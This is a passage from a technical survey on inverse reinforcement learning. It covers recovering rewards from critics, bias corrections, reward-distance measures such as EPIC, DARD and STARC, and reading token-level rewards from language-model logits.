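| Walker2d | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.3 | 22.0 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

FQE has the more accurate values in every task but by far the less accurate rewards. On Humanoid, its values are about six times better and its rewards about 80 times worse. Someone who chose the critic with the best values, or the one that trains the best agent, could easily invert the wrong one. Using FQE's older copy to compute the next value might reduce its reward error, since training used that copy's values.

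A critic with a small residual on the data can still give wrong rewards elsewhere when inverted. Suppose a log contains trips from A but no actions in B. A critic with Q(B,collect) = 100 and Q(A,go) = 72 has no residual on the log and gives the right reward for going, 0, but a wrong reward of 100 for collecting. Conversely, a critic with the correct Q(A,go) = 7.2 and a value of 0 for B is exact on every logged pair but gives a reward of 7.2 for going instead of 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack even one pair that the policy would reach from a logged pair, infinitely many wrong Q-functions have zero residual on the data.

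This probably explains much of the table. Because of the noise, every logged action differed from the one the expert would take, so the next values depended on state-action pairs that were not in the data. Residual minimization could set those values to whatever made the logged residuals small. The critic's error is the reward error accumulated along the expert's path, so its large value errors suggest that the reward errors are mostly at the expert's own actions, which may be the ones whose rewards we want to know.

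Zitovsky et al. (2022), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, defend the Bellman residual as a way to choose between critics. They attribute earlier discouraging results to poor estimates of the residual, and propose a better estimator, which they test on Atari data. A better estimate is useful for reward recovery even if the residual is a poor guide to choosing good agents, at least where the original rewards are available to compute it.

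### The double-sampling bias

When the dynamics are random, minimizing the residual from a log is harder than it looks. The obvious loss is the squared temporal-difference error for each logged transition, but, as with IQ-Learn's penalty, squaring single transitions adds a variance term. This is because, for any random number X, the average of X² equals the square of the average plus the variance. Taking X = Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γV(s′), where only s′ is random, gives

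E[(Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γV(s′))²] = (Bellman residual)² + γ²Var(V(s′)).

More data doesn't remove the variance. Because the variance depends on the critic, training can reduce the loss by making the critic's values for the possible next states more similar.

In the two-state example, the exact critic has a residual of 0 for going, but its average squared error is 0.81 × 16 = 12.96, because V(s′) is 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we have unlimited trips in which the agent always goes and, on reaching B, always collects. For any V(B), the best choice of Q(A,go) is 0.72V(B), which leaves a loss of 0.1296V(B)² per trip. Collecting happens on 80% of trips and adds 0.8(V(B) − 10)². The total is smallest at V(B) = 8.6. Inverting this critic gives the correct reward of 0 for going, but it gives 8.6 for collecting, even though every recorded collection paid 10.

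Q-learning with an older copy of the network avoids this bias. The variance of the copy's values doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it doesn't bias their updates. With a simulator, we can also avoid the bias by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action. The product of their temporal-difference errors averages to the squared residual, with no variance term. The problem is called double sampling because of this need for a second draw.

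*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* removes the bias using only one next state per action. The variance of V(s′) is the smallest average squared error that any prediction of V(s′) from (s,a) can achieve. So the method trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′), and subtracts its squared error:

(Bellman residual)² = E[(Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γV(s′))²] − γ² min over ζ of E[(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))²].

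The network ζ(s,a) predicts V(s′), and its best prediction is the average E[V(s′)], which the inverse Bellman operator needs. After training, the recovered reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), so there is no need to estimate the transition probabilities. An ordinary critic and a log of transitions are enough to fit ζ. If ζ is too high by d at some state-action pair, the recovered reward there is too low by γd, and the corrected loss understates the squared residual by γ²d².

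### Learning from demonstrations with the correction

The paper uses this correction to infer a Q-function from demonstrations, where the rewards are missing from the log. Besides the softmax rule, it assumes an anchor action with a known reward. Its loss has two parts:

−log π(a|s), on every recorded choice, plus the corrected squared residual, on choices of the anchor action only.

The first part fits the differences between Q-values in each state, and the second fixes their level. Neither contains an unknown reward, so the method can train Q directly. The algorithm, GLADIUS, alternately improves ζ and Q. Its loss isn't convex, but the paper proves that training reaches the global optimum if the network can represent the true Q-function and changes in its weights affect its outputs strongly enough. Sufficiently large, smooth networks satisfy the second condition with high probability.

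The main test is a simulated version of Harold Zurcher's problem. Keeping an engine has a cost equal to its mileage, which runs from 1 to 20, and replacing it costs 5. Mileage rises by a random 1 to 4 each period, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table gives the average percentage error of the recovered rewards over state-action pairs drawn from the expert's behaviour.

| Buses, observed for 100 periods each | Rust's method | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
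|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 119 | 46 |

GLADIUS matched Rust's method, which is impressive because only Rust's method was given the true transition probabilities and the fact that costs were proportional to mileage. The comparison with IQ-Learn is less informative because IQ-Learn doesn't use the anchor, so even a hundred times more data doesn't reduce its error.

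Adding irrelevant variables to the state made the problem harder for GLADIUS, but not impossible. With 1,000 buses, its error rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 11.4% with 100.

The estimates from 50 buses also show how reward errors accumulate. Rust's method estimated the cost per unit of mileage as 0.965 instead of 1 and the replacement cost as 4.81 instead of 5. These small errors changed the Q-value of keeping a nearly new engine from −52.5 to −50.3, an error of 2.2.

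### States and actions missing from the data

The averages in the table hide the rarely visited mileages, where GLADIUS did much worse. In the data from 50 buses, nobody kept an engine at mileage 10. GLADIUS estimated the Q-value of doing so as −66.2, when the true value was −62.1. The value of the next state was too low by only about 0.5, because an agent with such a worn engine nearly always replaces it and the data contain plenty of replacements. The critic's error therefore had almost nothing to cancel against:

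−4.15 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ −3.7.

The recovered reward was −13.7 instead of −10. Rust's method gave −9.7 because it assumes that cost rises linearly with mileage. If that is true, a line fitted to low mileages is also correct at high ones. The same assumption would cause errors if costs rose faster on old engines.

A critic's error at an unlogged pair can also corrupt the recovered rewards of logged pairs. Inverting a Q-learning critic requires the maximum over all actions in the next state, including those absent from the training data. If the critic rates one of these at 15 in state B, where the best real action is worth 10, the recovered reward for going drops to 7.2 − 10.8 = −3.6. Whether this happens depends on how the network generalizes. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that FQE relies on generalization during training as well as after it, because each round of targets uses values at pairs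 outside the data.

In demonstrations, the expert's policy determines which actions are missing. A softmax expert takes every action sometimes, so unlimited data would cover all the actions in every state the expert can reach. Real logs are finite, and the log of an estimated probability near 0 is unstable, so programmers often clip the estimates to a minimum such as 0.01. In the two-state example, this would change the log-probabilities of waiting and leaving from −6.2 and −10 to −4.6 for both. Given the correct rewards of 1 for waiting and 0 for leaving, the anchor calculation would then return 4.6 for collecting instead of 10, and 2.3 for going instead of 0. More data wouldn't fix these errors, because any estimate below 0.01 would still be replaced with 0.01.

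A more random expert covers more of the state space, but its choices reveal less about which actions it prefers. Tran and colleagues describe this as a trade-off governed by the temperature, and say that pooling many agents can ease it. However many agents there are, those that visit each state must differ enough from one another to reveal all the shared patterns of choice there. Otherwise, we can't determine what an agent that never visits the state would choose there.

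### From a policy to a reward in two estimates

The anchor calculation can use neural networks instead of tables. DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimates the demonstrator's policy. It then learns the anchor action's Q-value in each state from the transitions where the demonstrator took that action, and uses the policy's log-probabilities to compute the other actions' Q-values from it. A final regression estimates the reward. If the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action, DeepPQR has few transitions from which to learn that action's Q-value, and errors in it spread to the Q-values of every other action.

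GenPQR, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, generalizes the anchor and drops the last regression. In place of one known reward per state, it requires a known weighted average of the rewards:

Σ μ(a|s)r(s,a) = g(s),

where the analyst chooses the weights μ(a|s), which sum to 1 in each state, and the function g. The paper calls this an affine normalization. Putting all the weight on one action gives the ordinary anchor. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The weights can also be the demonstrator's own action probabilities, in which case g(s) is the average reward the demonstrator earns in state s. An analyst might estimate that from a separate dataset, such as hospital records that list patients' conditions and outcomes but not their treatments.

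The method then needs two estimates. The first is the log-probability of each action, which any classifier that outputs probabilities can provide. The second is the Q-function of an imaginary agent that chooses actions with probabilities μ and receives log π(a|s) − g(s) as its reward:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′)].

This is an ordinary policy-evaluation problem, so FQE can solve it from the log, using transitions from all actions. Writing W(s) = Σ μ(a|s)Q(s,a) for the imaginary agent's value, the recovered reward is

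r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − W(s) + g(s).

The reward log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] explains the demonstrator's choices for any function v. Setting v = −W gives log π(a|s) + γE[W(s′)] − W(s). By the equation for Q, the first two terms equal Q(s,a) + g(s), so the reward is Q(s,a) − W(s) + g(s), which is the formula. Its weighted average is W(s) − W(s) + g(s) = g(s), as the normalization requires.

The two-state example uses waiting (reward 1) and leaving (reward 0) as anchors. W(B) is the log-probability of leaving, which is −10, and W(A) is −6.2 − 1 = −7.2. Q for going is about 0 − 1 − 0.72 × 10 = −8.2. The recovered rewards are −8.2 + 7.2 + 1 = 0 for going and 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 for collecting, and both are correct.

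The last step compares actions within one state, so it avoids the regression for E[V(s′)] and its error. Any error in Q shared by all actions in a state also cancels, whereas under the inverse Bellman operator a constant error c in Q shifts the recovered reward by (1 − γ)c. The dynamics still affect the result through the equation for Q.

### What the error bound contains

The paper bounds the root-mean-square error of the recovered reward, averaged over the demonstrator's states and actions, by

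√C₁ × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in log π].

The error in Q is the distance between the fitted Q-function and the exact one for the estimated policy. The error in log π has a much larger multiplier because log π acts as a reward in the equation for Q, so its errors accumulate over future steps.

C₁, the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), measures how much the normalization relies on actions the demonstrator seldom takes. In B, the demonstrator leaves only once in 22,000 visits, so using leaving as the anchor there makes C₁ equal to 22,000 and its square root about 148. With going and collecting as the anchors, C₁ would be almost 1. An action the demonstrator takes more often is therefore a better anchor, provided we know its reward.

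C₂ multiplies C₁ by two state-coverage ratios. One is large if an agent that followed μ forever would often visit states that are rare in the data. The other is large if the recorded transitions often lead to states that such an agent would rarely visit. An anchor that the demonstrator takes regularly can therefore still be a poor choice if repeating it leads to states the demonstrator never visits.

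When FQE estimates Q, the paper further divides the error in Q into three parts. The first is left over from the starting guess and shrinks by a factor of γ in each round of regression. The second comes from the limited data in each regression, and the third from targets that the function class can't represent. Errors in the estimated policy also grow with 1/√p, where p is a lower bound on the action probabilities. A nearly deterministic demonstrator makes p small, so its reward is hard to recover even with a well-chosen anchor.

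An analyst usually can't compute these constants but can use them to identify possible sources of error. For example, in the paper's experiments, FQE with neural networks ran for eight rounds with γ = 0.9, and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The bound therefore allows a good part of the initial error to remain, although any error shared by all actions in a state will cancel.

### GenPQR against DeepPQR

The experiments use a simulated problem with five continuous state variables, five actions, nearly deterministic dynamics and an anchor whose reward is zero. Both methods used the same policy estimate from AIRL. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered rewards over 100 runs, with trajectories of ten steps.

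| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over DeepPQR when DeepPQR has only 311 anchor transitions to learn from, but a small one when it has 6,280. In the last row, the two methods' rewards correlate equally well with the true rewards, at 0.73. The gap widens again with more actions, because each action becomes rarer. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

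The policy estimate matters at least as much as the choice between the two methods. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, DeepPQR had an error of 0.79 and GenPQR 0.63 when both used AIRL's policy. Replacing AIRL with behavioural cloning reduced GenPQR's error to 0.37. This is unsurprising given the large multiplier on the error in log π.

Another experiment had 20 actions and a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. GenPQR used this dataset to estimate the average reward in each state. With 100 extra trajectories, the method was about as accurate as using the anchor. With 5,000, it reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.21. The error would have been 0.10 with the true policy and true average rewards. In all these simulations, the demonstrator followed the softmax rule at the assumed temperature and the normalization held, so the results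 measure estimation error. A real demonstrator could add errors of a different kind.

An analyst can't use error bounds with unknown constants to measure how uncertain a particular result is. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* provides confidence intervals for some quantities that depend on the reward, such as a policy's expected return or the value a decision maker could achieve with fewer actions available. It adds a correction that cancels most of the effect of errors in the estimated policy and dynamics, so both can be estimated with flexible machine-learning methods. The intervals are valid in large samples if the softmax model holds, the discount factor is correct and every action has a probability safely above zero.

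## Comparing a recovered reward with the true one

Researchers usually test reward recovery on simulated tasks, where they know the true reward. If the critic was trained on observed rewards, they can subtract the true reward from the recovered one, and any difference is an error. A reward inferred from behaviour may differ from the true one by a shaping term that no demonstration could reveal, so the test should ignore that term and count only other differences as errors.

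### Episode totals and single steps

One way to ignore shaping is to compare the returns of whole episodes. In the two-state example with Φ(B) = 5, an agent that reaches B and collects receives 0 and then 10 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, stored separately for each transition, it receives 4.5 and then 5. Both discounted returns are 9. The other episodes that start in A also have equal returns under the two rewards, so the returns correlate perfectly, even though the shaped reward for arriving in B is almost as large as the one for collecting there.

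Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this cancellation can fail when episodes start in different states. Suppose half of the episodes start in B and the agent always goes and collects. Shaping lowers the return of every episode that starts in B by 5, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.61. With Φ(B) = 20, the correlation is −0.21, although the best policy does not change.

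Varying episode lengths can cause the opposite error, making unrelated rewards look correlated. Suppose two rewards both average 1 per step and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Their per-step correlation is zero, but if episodes last anywhere from 100 to 1,000 steps, their undiscounted totals depend mostly on length and have a correlation of 0.99. IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99 on Hopper was also computed from episode totals, and Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so length may explain part of it. The experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) avoided variable-length episodes because the endings reveal information about the task. On the robot tasks, a penalty for falling over replaced the early ending, and the agent had to learn that penalty from feedback.

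Comparing rewards one step at a time avoids the problem with length but counts harmless shaping as an error. The table compares the shaped reward with the clipped one from earlier, in which collecting earns 1 instead of 10. The correlations weight the four state-action pairs equally.

| Reward | Wait | Go | Collect | Leave | Correlation with true reward | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
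| True | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | go |
| Shaped | 1 | 3.6 | 5 | −5 | 0.60 | go |
| Clipped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | wait |

The clipped reward has the higher correlation, but an agent trained on it waits in A and earns 1 when it could have earned 7.2 on average. The sample-by-sample correlations that Chen and colleagues report have the same weakness.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own proposal, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first rewrites each reward in a canonical form that does not depend on Φ:

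C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,U,Y) − r(s,U,Y) − γr(X,U,Y)].

Here X and Y are independent random states from the same distribution, and U is a random action. To check that Φ drops out, replace r with the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and write m for the average of Φ over the random states. The four terms become

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − [γ²m − γm] = 0.

The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. On a task where a point moves along a line from random starting positions, the EPIC distance between two equivalent rewards was below 0.001, while the same formula applied to their episode totals gave 0.56.

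EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so a distance of zero on well-chosen transitions carries over to new environments. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward, but the bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance. Returns can't differ by more than 200 in this case, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125.

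The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions we use to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward for a maze, identical to the true one except for a large value at a spot that agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on a random agent's, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two kinds of behaviour. Agents trained on the deceptive reward scored about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true one, so only the distance on the mixture was large enough to adequately signal the problem.

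### DARD

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it requires rewards for moves that cannot happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can take almost any value there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,U,Y′) − r(s,U,Y) − γr(Y,U,Y′)].

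In DARD, Y is a state that can follow s, and Y′ is one that can follow s′. The potentials cancel as before, and the last step is again a correlation. DARD is therefore invariant to the same differences as EPIC, but it needs a good transition model and assumes that the dynamics will stay the same.

Wulfe and colleagues compared two distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on a reward fitted directly to labels scored 82.3, about the same as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on a reward fitted to preferences scored 32.8. On transitions from random actions, EPIC put the preference-fitted reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the label-fitted one (0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, in line with the agents' scores, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-fitted reward and 0.050 for the label-fitted one.

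DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as when a robot moves a few millimetres per step towards a goal. Subtracting the local averages then leaves mostly noise. The last term can also pair Y with a state that cannot follow it, so impossible moves still have some influence.

Both methods have trouble with small samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions if any square could lead to any other. An agent that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400. When most transitions are missing from the sample, the averages no longer cancel the potentials properly. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to reduce this error. The paper also uses SRRD to classify agents by the rewards that IRL inferred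 from the agents' behaviour, and rewards from the same agent came out more similar under SRRD than under the older distances.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the environment's dynamics more fully. One version starts from any fixed policy π and replaces the reward with

E[r(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s),

which is the ordinary advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). For an agent that chooses by coin toss in the two-state example, both the true and the shaped reward give −1.3 for waiting, 1.3 for going, 5 for collecting and −5 for leaving. The next step divides these numbers by their overall size, and the last measures the distance between the two results. With the usual Euclidean distance, which here runs from 0 to 2, the shaped reward is at 0 from the true one and the clipped reward at 0.80.

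The STARC distance between two rewards does not change if either one is shaped, multiplied by a positive constant, or altered by moving reward between possible next states while keeping its average the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment.

The STARC distance d between the recovered and true rewards bounds regret in both directions. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the recovered reward rates at least as highly. The true return can fall by at most U × d × (best return − worst return), where U is a constant for the environment. Some such switch also loses at least L × d × (best return − worst return), where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's bound instead scales with the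 size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

In 49,152 comparisons on random problems with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. Noise inflated the estimates, but the four test rewards still ranked in the expected order. A sensible control is to measure the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it and treat the result as the zero point.

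Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs value functions, which take much more computation than EPIC's averages. The objection is weaker for a critic that evaluated a fixed policy, because the critic's Q − V is already the canonical form of the recovered reward, so only the true reward needs a new value function.

How we store a recovered reward also affects which distance we should use. Subtracting Φ(s) from Q changes the single-transition reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) by exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which EPIC cancels. But this formula gives misleading rewards when the dynamics differ from those in training, as in the closed-road example, and EPIC pairs states without regard to the dynamics. Storing one average reward per state and action solves this problem, but the shaping term becomes γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which EPIC doesn't cancel. STARC handles both forms in the original environment.

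If the environment changes, we can compute STARC with the new dynamics. On the deteriorated road, where going succeeds only 10% of the time, the distance between the averaged shaped reward and the true one rises from 0 to 0.31. The increase is correct, because an agent that optimizes the shaped reward now tries to go to B when it should wait.

None of the three distances depends on the reward's scale. This is harmless for an agent that always takes the best action, but a softmax agent at a fixed temperature becomes less random when its rewards double, so we have to check the scale separately to predict its behaviour.

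### Retraining as a test

The older test trains a new agent on the recovered reward and scores the agent with the true one. This shows whether a particular algorithm can learn the task from the recovered reward, which no measure of distance between the two rewards can show. However, a low score may be due to the algorithm, and an agent can score well even if the recovered reward has serious errors. Suppose a user ranks three destinations and the recovered reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the best destination, but if that one closes, it goes to the worst instead of the second best.

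It is important to test a recovered reward by training a new agent on it. When Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL in Fu and colleagues' maze, the agents that learned alongside the reward scored about −5, matching agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored between −27 and −31, even though Fu and colleagues had successfully transferred a state-only reward in that task.

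*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with rewards learned from preferences. On a simulated running robot, giving the original agent more training between rounds of feedback improved its own score but made the finished reward worse for training new agents. As with AIRL, a likely reason is that a skilled agent produces few examples of the mistakes a beginner makes.

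The length of retraining matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents trained on corrected rewards performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic simulation. But in glucose monitoring, performance fell when training ran for many more steps than were used to correct the reward.

Early endings can also produce good scores by accident. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of test tasks to detect this. In both, the agent can end the episode or continue, but each step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method that always makes agents finish early does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn 1, so we should run both tasks.

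Retraining in a changed environment is a stricter test, but passing it only shows that the recovered reward works for the change we tried. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff that have the same best path when moves are reliable. When the agent may slip, one of them makes a detour worthwhile, so retraining would distinguish the two rewards only on the slippery grid. If we compute rewards from a critic, we should average them over next states under the old dynamics before running such a test, because single-transition rewards reproduce the old policy in any environment.

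| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Subtracting one reward from the other | Is each number right? |
| Correlating episode totals | Do the rewards score these episodes alike? |
| EPIC | Apart from shaping and scale, do the rewards agree, even on impossible moves? |
| DARD | Apart from shaping and scale, do they agree on roughly realistic moves? |
| STARC | Do they rank all policies alike in this environment? |
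| Retraining in the original environment | Can a new agent learn the task from this reward? |
| Retraining in a changed environment | Does the reward still work after this change? |

Recent work on rewards computed from Q-functions still evaluates them mainly through correlations and retraining. Chen and colleagues trained new agents in the original mazes and kitchen, and on the other two tasks they tested whether the reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones. These tests are useful for checking whether the reward works where it was learned, but they don't show whether it would still work under new dynamics, which STARC could help establish.

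Every test in the table also treats the true reward as the standard, but that reward may describe the task badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

### Simplifying a reward for inspection

Outside benchmarks there is usually no true reward to compare with, so people have to inspect the recovered reward and judge whether it makes sense. Shaping can make this very hard. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search over potentials for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next,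 which favours smooth rewards.

One study took a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal and added several kinds of shaping, including a random potential that made a plot of the reward unreadable. Simplifying the shaped reward under either measure recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned by AIRL or from preferences remained noisy even after simplification. Since the method can remove any shaping, the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned rewards.

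The simplest equivalent reward may not be the one used in training. In the two-state example, the version with the smallest average absolute reward over the four state-action pairs has Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 1.39. It gives 0 for waiting, 0 for going, 8.61 for collecting and −1.39 for leaving. This removes the reward for waiting and adds a penalty for leaving that was not in the training reward. Someone checking whether the agent was rewarded for waiting would wrongly conclude that it was not. With an exact critic, there is no reason to take this risk, because the unsimplified reward is already the correct one.

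A simplified reward may also suggest a different policy from the one an agent learns when trained on the original reward because, as Jenner and Gleave note, shaping makes some tasks easier to learn and others harder.

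## Reading rewards from language-model logits

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax of the logits gives the tokens' probabilities, just as the softmax of soft Q-values gives a policy. We can therefore try treating the logits as Q-values and inverting the Bellman equation, which would give a reward for every token without any reward data.

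### Text as a decision problem

The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore known and deterministic, so nobody has to estimate P, and the expectation over next states disappears. Most work on the subject also sets γ = 1. This is safe because every response ends, and working backwards from the end still gives each reward exactly one Q-function, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q*. At temperature 1 the inverse Bellman operator becomes

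r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′), where V is the soft value.

One pass of the model over a finished response gives all the logits that this formula needs.

The dynamics are deterministic only while the model writes without interruption. If a user replies or a search tool returns a page, the next state is random, and the formula gives a single-transition reward with the faults described earlier.

*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* linked token prediction to soft Q-values in 2018. It proved, by working backwards from the last token, that a certain set of token-level training targets equals the optimal soft Q-values.

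### From next-token training to a token reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training already solves an IRL problem. They start from the objective behind IQ-Learn and leave out the penalty on large rewards. In the offline version, that leaves only the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which here are the tokens of the training text. Next-token training maximizes the same quantity. The logits of a trained model are therefore a solution, and the inverse Bellman operator turns them into what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward:

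r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The proof is correct, and it is short because the two problems are identical without the penalty. But the objective then doesn't include the next state, so the same logits would solve the problem for any discount and any dynamics. Training makes the differences between logits match how often each token occurs, but it doesn't otherwise make a logit predict anything about the rest of the text.

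According to *Q-SFT* (2024), fine-tuning a language model to estimate values usually requires adding an output layer with new weights, because learning values is very different from predicting the next token.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. That includes a model with random weights, so we can't infer from the result whether the reward is one anybody cares about.

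### Whose reward the text reflects

To get a useful reward, we have to assume the training text came from people who write near-optimally for the reward we want. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the argument's assumptions. Li and colleagues' error bounds likewise assume an expert who follows the softmax rule for the true reward.

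Web text fits this assumption poorly. Suppose 73% of the pages that answer some question repeat a popular misconception and 27% give the correct answer, each in a single token. The reward recovered from a model that has learned these frequencies is about 1 higher for the misconception than for the correct answer. The rewards accurately reflect how often people write each answer, but they are a bad guide to which answer is true.

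Even when most writers are right, a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a correct one, because probability is divided among wordings. Suppose 80% of writers give the right answer, in eight equally common wordings, and 20% give a wrong answer that has only one usual wording. Each correct response then has probability 0.1 and the wrong one has 0.2, so the wrong one gets the higher reward. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen answers makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't remove this effect.

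### The missing offset

Adding a constant to all the logits in one context leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged, so next-token training does not determine V(s). V(s) depends instead on the initial weights, the architecture and the optimizer, so the token rewards contain an arbitrary shaping term. Some training recipes add a small penalty that pulls V(s) towards zero, which makes the endogenous reward close to the plain log-probability.

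Suppose a response has two tokens. In the first context, the chosen token has a logit of 2 and the only alternative has a logit of 1, so V = 2.31. In the second context, the chosen token's logit is again 1 higher than the alternative's, but the two logits could be 5 and 4 or, with a different offset, 0 and −1.

| Reward | Second logits 5 and 4 | Second logits 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 − 5.31 = −3.31 | 2 − 0.31 = 1.69 |
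| Second token | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Both models write the same text with the same probabilities, but someone who inspected the token rewards would conclude that the first model was penalized for its first token and the second was rewarded for it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the true reward, and they make no claim about the error in individual token rewards. Cundy and Ermon had earlier treated logits as Q-values, but they kept the penalty and the discount, so their training objective restricts the offset in the same way as IQ-Learn's.

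### Adding up a response

The totals in the table agree because neighbouring values cancel, as they do for any shaping bonus. For a response with tokens a₁ to a_T, the endogenous rewards add up to

Σ [log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})] = log π(response | prompt) + V(s₁) − V(s_end).

V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, and V(s_end) is 0 if we count no reward after the end. In the example, the two log-probabilities add up to −0.63, and adding V(s₁) = 2.31 gives 1.69, up to rounding.

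If two responses have the same prompt, the model is therefore more likely to write the one with the higher total. Longer responses tend to score lower because no token has a positive log-probability. The comparison is invalid if code reads V(s_end) from the logits after the last token, or scores a response that a length limit cut short, because V(s_end) then differs between responses.

Li and colleagues defend the reward by arguing that it is mainly used to compare responses, which doesn't require the offset. They prove that if the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the expert's for every token in every context, its predicted preferences at temperature 1 differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where H is the length of a response. For a 1,000-token response, this bound limits the error only if ε is below 0.002. The condition must also hold in contexts that no training text contains,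 and Cundy and Ermon note that maximum-likelihood training leaves the model's behaviour there essentially undetermined.

In their experiments, however, they weight the rewards before summing them. According to an appendix, they multiply the reward of the token at position h by 0.95^(h−1), or, on one benchmark, by 0.93^(h−1) with a minimum of 0.03. The values then no longer cancel. With a weight of 0.95 on the second token, the totals in the example become 1.44 and 1.69, so a rival response with a score of 1.5 would rank above one model's response and below the other's, although the two models have identical probabilities. For the 0.95 weights, computing each token's reward as Q(s,a) − 0.95V(s′) would restore the cancellation and make both totals 1.70.

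### Implicit rewards from preference training

Another token reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred. The method assumes that the model maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Let α be the strength of the penalty and π_ref the reference model's probabilities. The Bellman equation is then

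Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′).

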